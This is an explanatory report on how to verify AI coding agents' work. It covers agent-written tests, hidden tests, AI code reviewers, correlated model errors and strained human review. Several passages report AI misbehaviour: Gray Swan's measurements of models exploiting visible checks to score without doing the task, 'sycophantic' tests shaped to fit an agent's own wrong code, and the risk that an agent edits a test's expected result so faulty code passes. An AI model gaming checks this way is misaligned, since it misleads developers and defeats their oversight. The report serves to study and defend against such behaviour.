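One of the changes included a useful test. Devin reported that it had cut the running time of a scheduling function in the Cal.com project from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test that failed if the function took more than 2 seconds. If the reported times are right, the old code fails this test and the new code passes it. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. The pull request was merged about an hour after it opened, and nobody on it had reported rerunning the measurement.

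Tests that agents write can catch slips well. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that already solved the task and counted how many made a test fail. The agents' new tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the hidden tests missed. Because the code was correct to begin with, the experiment shows how well tests protect it against later damage, but not whether the agent would have noticed that it had misunderstood the task.

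Task A shows the difference. Suppose there are 120 orders, 10 of them in dispute, and the agent writes this:

```
listed = [o for o in orders if not o.disputed]
total = len(listed)
```

The total comes to 110, and the agent's own test, based on the same misreading, also expects 110. The test fails on the old code, because the old page showed no total, and passes on the new code. It meets the fail-then-pass standard, but the company's lawyers will still see the wrong number. SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering*, a guide for developers who work with agents, calls this "sycophantic testing", meaning tests that fit the code the agent has just written instead of the requirement.

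The guide recommends writing the tests before asking for the code. For Task A, the developer could write a test in advance that requires the total to be 120 when 10 of 120 orders are in dispute, and the agent's code would fail it. If the agent can run this test while it works, the failure will lead it to reread the request, and it will probably correct the total without help.

The example data matter as much as the timing. If the test includes no disputed orders, both readings of the rule give 120 and the wrong code passes. A good criterion uses a case where the likely misunderstanding gives a different result from the correct reading. The developer also has to stop the agent from editing the test, because changing the expected result from 120 to 110 would let the wrong code pass. A criterion protects only against misunderstandings its writer thought of.

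### Hidden tests

Hiding tests from an agent keeps it from adjusting its code to fit them, which matters because some models exploit visible checks. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score without doing the assigned task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

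METR's study measures what hidden tests miss, since every change in its main analysis had passed them. Hidden tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Pro. Any team could use Cognition's method for finding such faults. The test writer first tries to pass the test with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might. If it passes, the test is too loose. The test writer then writes a correct solution that differs from the expected one. If that solution fails, the test is too strict.

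A hidden test also stops being hidden once the developer pastes its failure message into the agent's prompt. The agent may then fix only that case and leave the underlying mistake, so it's worth keeping a few tests back for the final check.

### Randomly generated inputs

A developer can state properties that should always hold and have a program test them on thousands of random inputs, instead of choosing examples by hand. For Task A, the properties might be that no page holds more than 50 orders, that every undisputed order appears on exactly one page, and that the total equals the number of all orders. This finds errors that nobody thought to write a test for.

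Random tests can still miss rare errors. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a run of 1,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing it, and a run of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Random inputs may also never include the case that triggers the bug. For example, databases don't guarantee a fixed order for rows with the same sorting value, so two orders placed at the same moment may swap places between one page request and the next. A customer-service worker could then see one of them twice and never see the other. If the test program gives its random orders times that are precise to the microsecond, it will almost never create a tie unless the developer adds ties deliberately.

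### Comparison with a trusted version

When an agent rewrites or speeds up software that already works, a program can test the new version by running both versions on the same inputs and listing the differences. Microsoft's guide, which draws on work with companies replacing old COBOL systems, recommends doing this on a sample that resembles real data. The highest level on the guide's scale is a parallel run, in which both versions process live traffic and the team measures how often they disagree. Even a parallel run shows only that the new version is right for the current workload.

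Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison is worth making. Of the 30 merged speed-ups they ran, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover, which a speed-up doesn't normally need to do.

For Task A, the old page lists every order in one long table. The new pages, when joined, should differ from that table by exactly the 10 disputed orders, and the new total should equal the number of rows in the old table. This comparison can't test behaviour the old version lacked, such as the division into pages, and any bug in the old version will count as correct.

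### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every possible input. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it, so nobody has to read the proof itself.

People still have to read the specification. If it states that the total equals the number of listed orders, the agent's wrong code satisfies it, and the proof holds for every possible set of orders. A proof also depends on assumptions about things outside the code, such as how the database sorts its rows. Proofs work best where the requirement is short and settled, as in sorting or encryption. Most web pages have no such specification, and for an orders page, writing one would probably take more effort than reading the code.

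## Can another AI model check the work?

Automated tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. A reviewer who reads both the developer's request and the agent's code could notice a wrong total without any test. A second AI model can do this review, often for about a dollar per change. Whether it notices the error depends on what it is given to read and how similar it is to the model that wrote the code.

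### How an AI review works

An AI review usually starts when someone opens a pull request. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes a minimal version. A script prompts Codex to review a change "made by another engineer", requires the answer in a fixed format, and posts each finding as a comment beside the relevant line.

The simplest reviewers read only the added and removed lines, which is fast but hides how the rest of the project uses the changed code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its own reviewer. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole project and run code, and special training improved it further. However, *AACR-Bench* (2026) names irrelevant code, pulled in by automatic search, as a significant cause of wrong comments.

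A reviewer may also receive the developer's request and the test results. For Task A, the request matters most because it contains the rule about disputed orders. A reviewer who hasn't read that rule has no reason to question the line `total = len(listed)`, which is ordinary pagination code.

The model then lists possible faults, often with a severity for each. Many turn out to be wrong, so a second pass usually filters the list. One prompt that *AACR-Bench* reproduces tells the reviewer to leave out style preferences and anything it isn't certain about, and then has another agent confirm that each remaining issue is real.

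Trębacz and colleagues decide how strict the filter should be by weighing what a comment saves against what it costs:

expected benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct review comment saves an hour of debugging, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes, then a comment is worth posting when it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. The threshold would be far lower for a fault that could delete customer data, while a comment about a typo may not be worth posting even when it is correct. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

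### One general reviewer or several specialised ones

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, tried both. Its engineers first gave one model the changed lines and a rough prompt asking it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling that the code already had.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven AI reviewers, each with its own instructions for an area such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating model merges duplicate findings, drops speculative ones, checks uncertain ones against the source code, and approves or blocks the change. The engineers found it most useful to tell each reviewer what not to report. For example, the security reviewer must ignore risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A change of ten lines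 or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, while any change to security files gets the full set.

In the 30 days to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews, averaging 1.2 findings and $1.19 per review. Developers overrode it on 0.6% of the changes. The override rate is a poor measure of accuracy because the system leans towards approval and developers need the override only when it blocks them.

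Anthropic's reviewer also runs several agents in parallel, then checks their findings and ranks them by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review averages about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The share of the company's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

Neither company has published a catch rate for its specialised reviewers or a side-by-side test against one well-instructed general reviewer. Cloudflare's first attempt was crude, so better instructions may explain much of the improvement. Specialised reviewers are a sensible idea, but for now the evidence for them is engineers' experience.

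### How many faults AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers catch bugs by tracing known bugs in popular Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them. A reviewer succeeded if any of its comments identified the bug. The study tested four models on 174 pull requests, both with a single reading of the change and with the model criticising and revising its own review. It also tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

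GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with self-criticism did best, each finding about 33% of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Self-criticism raised every model's catch rate by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and on which of three other models judged the comments. This is better evidence for a second pass than anything the companies have published.

These reviewers would probably find more than a third of a typical batch of bugs, because every bug in this test had already passed whatever checks its project used and been merged. But Pereira and colleagues also made the test easier by removing bugs that a model judged impossible to spot from the code. The best two reviewers found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium ones.

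The share of a reviewer's comments that are useful is a poor guide to the share of bugs it catches. The judges rated 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it missed more than 90% of the known bugs. A team would not discover this by asking its developers whether they liked the reviewer.

Developers in public projects are harder to please than those judges. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, that received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. In 43.3% of the rejections, the problem did not exist. In one such case, CodeRabbit warned that a pagination feature would load pages forever, but the server already prevented this. In another 23.7% of the rejections, the developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose. Acceptance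 rose by about half a percentage point a month up to September 2025. More than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects got no reply, and the study could not determine whether developers fixed those problems without replying or ignored them.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

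*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher figure, with 12 of 13 review agents averaging below 60% useful comments. The study examined 3,109 pull requests, but this figure covers only the 98 that review agents alone had commented on and that the projects then closed without merging. The study counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords for problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, so a comment that "the total leaves out disputed orders" might count as noise. The one agent above 60% had reviewed a single request.

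In the same study, projects merged 45.2% of the requests with only AI comments and 68.4% of those with only human comments. Chowdhury and colleagues link the gap to noisy reviews, but they did not score the comments on merged requests, so they can't show that abandoned requests had noisier comments. People may also spend their time on requests that already look worth merging.

The AI laboratories report better results from their own engineers. At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Neither figure measures the share of bugs that the reviewer catches. They also measure different things from each other, because a comment that a developer ignores lowers OpenAI's figure but doesn't change Anthropic's.

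### Why a second model may accept the same mistake

Much AI review on GitHub comes from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests written by one AI product and reviewed by the same product or another. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both, although a product can run more than one model.

Such a reviewer has probably learned from the same public code as the agent, so the wrong total in Task A would look normal to it for the same reason that the agent wrote it. The agent's explanation can also mislead the reviewer. If it reads the agent's note that "the total counts the orders shown", it may check the code against the note and never go back to the request. GitLab, which makes software for development teams, warns in its guidance on agents that a reviewer may agree with the author only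 because they share assumptions.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so it looked for signs that the reviewer shares the writer's errors. Review comments on pull requests written by Codex were followed by code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those written by humans. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and the bugs in the two groups may differ in difficulty, but both differences are in the direction expected if the writer and reviewer share errors.

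Multiple-choice questions make shared mistakes easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or when they are individually more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites its finding that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time.

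*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

Choosing a reviewer that differs more from the author model helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write and compared their wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike, so even those pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

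Human errors overlap too. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

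One large study seems to contradict this. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors by seven models and found that error patterns differed substantially between them. But it covers only code that failed to compile or crashed, and a build or a first run would reveal most of those failures. It leaves out code that runs but gives the wrong result, where a reviewer is most needed.

### What a fresh session gains

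The easiest remedy is to have the same model review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. This might help because, in earlier work, 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors were presented as someone else's.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways.

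| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, again | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New session with the request | The request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New session without the request | Only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

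Review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but did not significantly beat a single review there. Song first reported a significant advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run with unreliable records. The test may underestimate the benefit of a new session, because the errors were planted, and a model might defend mistakes it made itself.

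### What a different model gains

Song's later experiment added reviewers from other companies. One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it is a stronger reviewer rather than because it differs from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

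Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that it also matters which model writes the draft and which reviews it. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each problem and its draft and wrote the final program, without being able to run any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
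|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

A reviewer of Claude's drafts could fix 10 errors but risked breaking 106 correct programs. Agents' work on familiar problems is also mostly right, so a reviewer should comment on it and leave the rewriting to someone who can run the tests. A simpler option is to use Claude alone, which did about as well as GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at roughly half the cost.

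A different model can also be less suspicious, rejecting fewer right answers but missing more wrong ones. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. When it reviewed its own answers, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones and 18 of the 52 right ones. A reviewer from another family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 27 wrong answers and only one right one. After one round of revision, accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with the other model, but 100 problems are too few to tell whether that difference is real. A third reviewer, too weak to solve the problems, changed no answers and doubled the cost.

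Tanveer concludes that precision matters more than the detection rate. That holds if the author revises whatever the reviewer rejects. If a team discards rejected answers instead, the stricter reviewer, self-review, looks better, since 7 of the 41 answers it accepted were wrong (17%), compared with 21 of the 72 accepted by the other model (29%). The other model was also more lenient partly because Tanveer counted its unreadable reviews, 16% of the total, as acceptances.

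### What to withhold and what to demand

Song also tried withholding the original request from the reviewers. The combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker outside models and fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. These differences are too small to act on without a statistical test. Most of the planted errors were visible in the work itself. But in Task A, a reviewer would need the request to know that the total should be 120.

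It makes more sense to withhold the agent's explanation and any earlier reviews from the reviewer. In a pilot that Song describes, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. None of these studies measured the effect of hiding the explanation alone.

Requiring evidence addresses a different weakness, which is that AI reviewers tend to find fault with correct code. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts can make this worse, because detailed instructions to look for faults lead the model to report ones that aren't there. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) cites researchers who investigated such rejections by running executable checks. A team can do the same in its reviews by accepting a finding only if the reviewer supplies a test that fails on the agent's code. OpenAI's results with code execution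 suggest that this would help, although they don't isolate the effect of requiring a test.

A failing test proves only that the code and the test don't match. If a reviewer misread the garden-tool company's rule, it could write a test that expects 110 orders, run it on correct code that returns 120, and present the failure as proof of a bug. A developer still has to compare the test with the request, but that means checking one number instead of reading the whole change.

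The demand also doesn't help with faults that the reviewer never suspects. To look for those, a developer can give a fresh model the request but not the code, ask it to write tests, and run them on the agent's work. This catches a misreading of the request unless both models share it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study in which tests written by language models mirrored the models' own errors, while human errors were much more varied. Someone at the company should therefore write the test for the disputed orders, and models can write the rest.

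Using a reviewer model from a different company helps little on Task B, because no company's model has trained on the warehouse language. A second model can still check whether the rule about disputed orders matches the request.

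## How well do people review finished work?

Careful human review catches faults that tests miss. Maintainers in a METR study, for example, rejected changes for poor quality and for damaging other code. In ordinary work, though, the queue of changes to review grows as fast as agents can write them. Researchers have mostly studied everyday review indirectly, by measuring how often people look at a change, how much they write about it and whether the team later undoes it.

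### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they each merged per month, with the help of AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

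Developers started using AI at different times, and the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would overstate the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 to 26 pull requests a month (up 30%) while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (up 10%), the method attributes an increase of about 18% to AI (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption, but nobody assigned the tools at random.

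Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI in their more conservative model, with a jump of about 12% at first use and the rest building up as developers used the tools more. Estimates of the average gain after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the second-lowest, 18%, was not statistically significant.

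The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review and more to read in each.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
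| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the old volume, 11 of them without human review, there are 310 at the new volume, about 99 of them without it.

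By the same arithmetic, however, requests with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have commented on as many requests as they had time for, with the extra work going to silent approval, AI review or both. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading of a sound change, but the company's records can't distinguish these from approvals given after a glance.

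AI reviewers became the most common check, although the best ones that Pereira and colleagues tested found only about a third of known bugs. Late in the period, the company also began approving some requests automatically after an AI review. Requests that received written comments from a person still took longer than before. In 2026, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

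### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence of quality

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and it did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. A manager could conclude that the lost human review had been catching very little.

But a team reverts a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If review then becomes less thorough, 8% of changes might be faulty while the team notices and reverts only a quarter of them. The revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with unnoticed faults has risen from 2% to 6%. The company's figures are as consistent with this scenario as with one in which quality stayed the same.

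He and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The share of changes reverted becomes diluted as volume grows, and the company's label for AI-written work may skew towards safer changes. Neither reverts nor quick follow-up fixes reveal hidden defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

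They tested whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. In the week after merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another change. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that the extra bug fixes reflect busier developers more than worse changes. The test could not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. The researchers treat all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

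### Smaller gains in older code

AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% increase was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was. Familiarity might explain the difference, since newer repositories tend to use tools that are common in recent public code.

The study can't separate the effect of familiarity from other differences between the old and new code. The company's old core is Ruby code from 2012, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, so age and technology changed together. Both the old and new code are private, so the models have probably trained on neither. Old systems are also harder for people to change, because more of the business depends on them. The figures count pull requests, so they don't show whether the agents made more mistakes in the old code.

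Developers interviewed at another company said that AI struggles in old codebases that mix several generations of conventions, because it can't always tell which one to follow. An agent could be proficient in the language and still copy a pattern that the team is trying to get rid of.

### Review in public projects

People seem to review little of the work that agents do in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% received no review of any kind. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

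The gap mostly disappears within the same repositories, where people took part in reviewing about 30% of agent requests and about 31% of human ones. But about a quarter of human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human requests. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), so even these figures overstate how much evaluation took place.

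Reviewers also write fewer comments relative to the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on pull requests with traces of AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before AI coding tools were common. For pull requests without such traces, the figure was 46%, though some of those probably contained AI-written code too, because developers often leave no trace of it.

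Fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean less careful reading. Regular contributors' output in these projects nearly tripled, and a long, repetitive test file may need no more comments than a short one. A simpler measure is the share of requests with a human review, which stayed at about 80% for work without traces of AI. It was typically about 8 points lower for work with traces, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. The exception was accounts that merged 300 or more requests in a quarter, where the review rate fell below 30%.

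Individual reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent requests over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. In the same repositories, approval of human-written requests fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got used to approving agents' work.

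That is plausible, but agents also improved during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality, so it could not check whether the extra trust was deserved. The two trends also overlap, because GitHub records a review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. Someone who stops leaving comment-only reviews will therefore show a higher approval rate even if they are no easier to satisfy.

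Revert rates in public projects vary more between agents than between agents and people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days each.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | No clear difference |
| Cursor | 11.4% | No clear difference |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | No clear difference |
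| Devin | 14.5% | Higher |

This table isn't a reliable basis for choosing an agent. Developers decide which agent gets which task, so Codex may have received easier ones. The human requests came from 810 repositories, while the agents' came from a much wider set. Kraishan counted a request as reverted if a later commit to its most-changed file had a revert-style message, which probably caught some reverts of unrelated changes. The data end in July 2025, so they describe old versions of all five agents.

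How long code lasts before someone changes it is an equally unreliable measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines and compared agent code with human code under many defensible sets of analysis choices. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one repository often change together in a single commit, and when the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. Moreover, code can last either because it is good or because people are afraid to change it.

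### What reviewers say about the work

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company about code review and surveyed 2,590 others. Three of the researchers work at Microsoft. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. About 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, so developers with strong feelings about review may be over-represented.

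Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI tools now fix many small faults before a person looks, and because there is too much code to read every line. 56% also said that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

The survey's questions about what had become more or less common since AI-assisted writing began show where the extra burden comes from.

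| What reviewers encounter | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors who cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 40% | 26% |
| Code that ignores the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| Descriptions that lack the necessary context | 20% | 47% |

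One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to review changes more or less closely depending on the author's record. That no longer works when the reviewer doesn't know how much of the change the author wrote or read, so every change now needs to be reviewed as closely as an intern's once was.

AI hasn't clearly made it easier to keep up with reviews. Newman and colleagues compared four measures of AI use in review with how hard people found it to keep up, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty. Interviewees suggested that reviewers turn to AI when they get too many requests, in which case we can't tell from the survey whether the tools help. Most respondents thought that they do, with 78% saying that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68%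 that it had made them faster. But AI comments also create work, since 89% of respondents check whether they are valid.

Respondents also named the two practices that had helped them most, other than AI review.

| Practice | Have used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and the decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
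| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |

Practices that few respondents had encountered could hardly rank high in such a list. Only 18% had encountered a size limit, but well over half of them put it in their top two, so it may deserve more attention than its position suggests. Respondents rated an AI review before the request reaches a person as the most helpful way to use AI. These are opinions about what eases the work, and the study did not measure whether any of the practices reduces the number of faults that reviewers miss.

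Self-review is particularly weak on familiar problems. A developer who overlooked the rule about disputed orders when delegating Task A will probably overlook it again when checking the result. Self-review does catch careless errors, which leaves the second reviewer more time to consider the request itself.

### Why familiar-looking code is hard to review

The surface of human-written code often hints at its quality. An awkward name or inconsistent layout may mark where the author was unsure, and a thin description may mean the author hadn't thought the change through. An agent, however, writes a mistaken line as smoothly as a correct one. Rahman, Alam and colleagues point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) that a pull request can have plausible code, a polished description and generated tests and still leave a reviewer unsure whether it fits the project.

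The Microsoft survey is consistent with this. Respondents saw better descriptions and no clear change in how well code followed conventions, but more of them reported an increase in subtly incorrect code than a decrease. In one interviewee's example, an AI-written change fixed the reported problem but broke the method people use to read mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after the code was merged.

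On a familiar problem, a human reviewer can share the agent's blind spot, just as an AI reviewer can. A developer who has read the code for hundreds of order lists will read `total = len(listed)` without questioning it. An unusual method would at least have attracted attention.

### What to look at first

A reviewer of familiar work can leave syntax, formatting and invented package names to automated checks. The most useful first step is to read the request before the code or the agent's summary, and write down what the finished work should do. For Task A, which has 120 orders, 10 of them in dispute, the reviewer might write "50 to a page, 110 in the list, total 120". A reviewer who reads the code first may accept its version of the rule without question.

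The reviewer should next check where the request differs from the usual case. In Task A, that means finding the line that computes the total before reading anything else, and running the page with a disputed order in the data. Another quick test is to ask the author why the line is written that way. An author who can't answer probably hasn't checked it.

Checking whether an agent followed local rules takes a reviewer who knows the project, because the changed lines don't show what the agent should have used instead. In one public project, an agent's documentation recommended a basic function for evaluating data. A reviewer pointed out that the project usually used a faster version, defined in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag (2026) gives this example in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* and estimates that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent requests named existing code outside the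 change. Farrag's method misses many such comments, so the true share is probably higher.

The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, though the pattern was clearest between small and mid-sized projects. Human-written requests showed much the same pattern, so people need these reminders too. For the orders page, the reviewer might search for a function that already counts orders for the company's monthly reports. If there is one, the agent should have used it, and it may handle disputed orders correctly.

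Reviewers should check the size of a change before reading it, because they can review it carefully only if it is small enough. The line that computes the total is easier to miss among 2,000 changed lines than among 60. Splitting one list into pages should take a modest number of lines. If the agent has also renamed variables in thirty other files, the reviewer should send the request back and ask for the two jobs separately.

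## How well do people check an agent's actions before they happen?

By the time anyone reviews a pull request, the agent has already run its commands. On Task A it might have opened files, run the tests, installed a package and filled a database with sample orders. Most of these actions do no lasting harm even when they are mistakes, but a few do, and a person or an automated check has to stop those before they run.

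### Which actions need a check beforehand

How much an action needs checking depends on whether anyone can undo it and how far its effects reach. All four examples could come up in Task A.

| | Affects only the developer's own copy | Affects other people or live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a file that version control tracks | Releasing the new orders page |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Discarding a day's unsaved changes | Deleting the live orders, or emailing every customer |

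Version control stores earlier versions of each file, so the developer can leave ordinary edits for a later review. A faulty release takes minutes to reverse, but staff may act on a wrong total in the meantime. An action that deletes live orders or emails every customer is worth interrupting the developer to check first.

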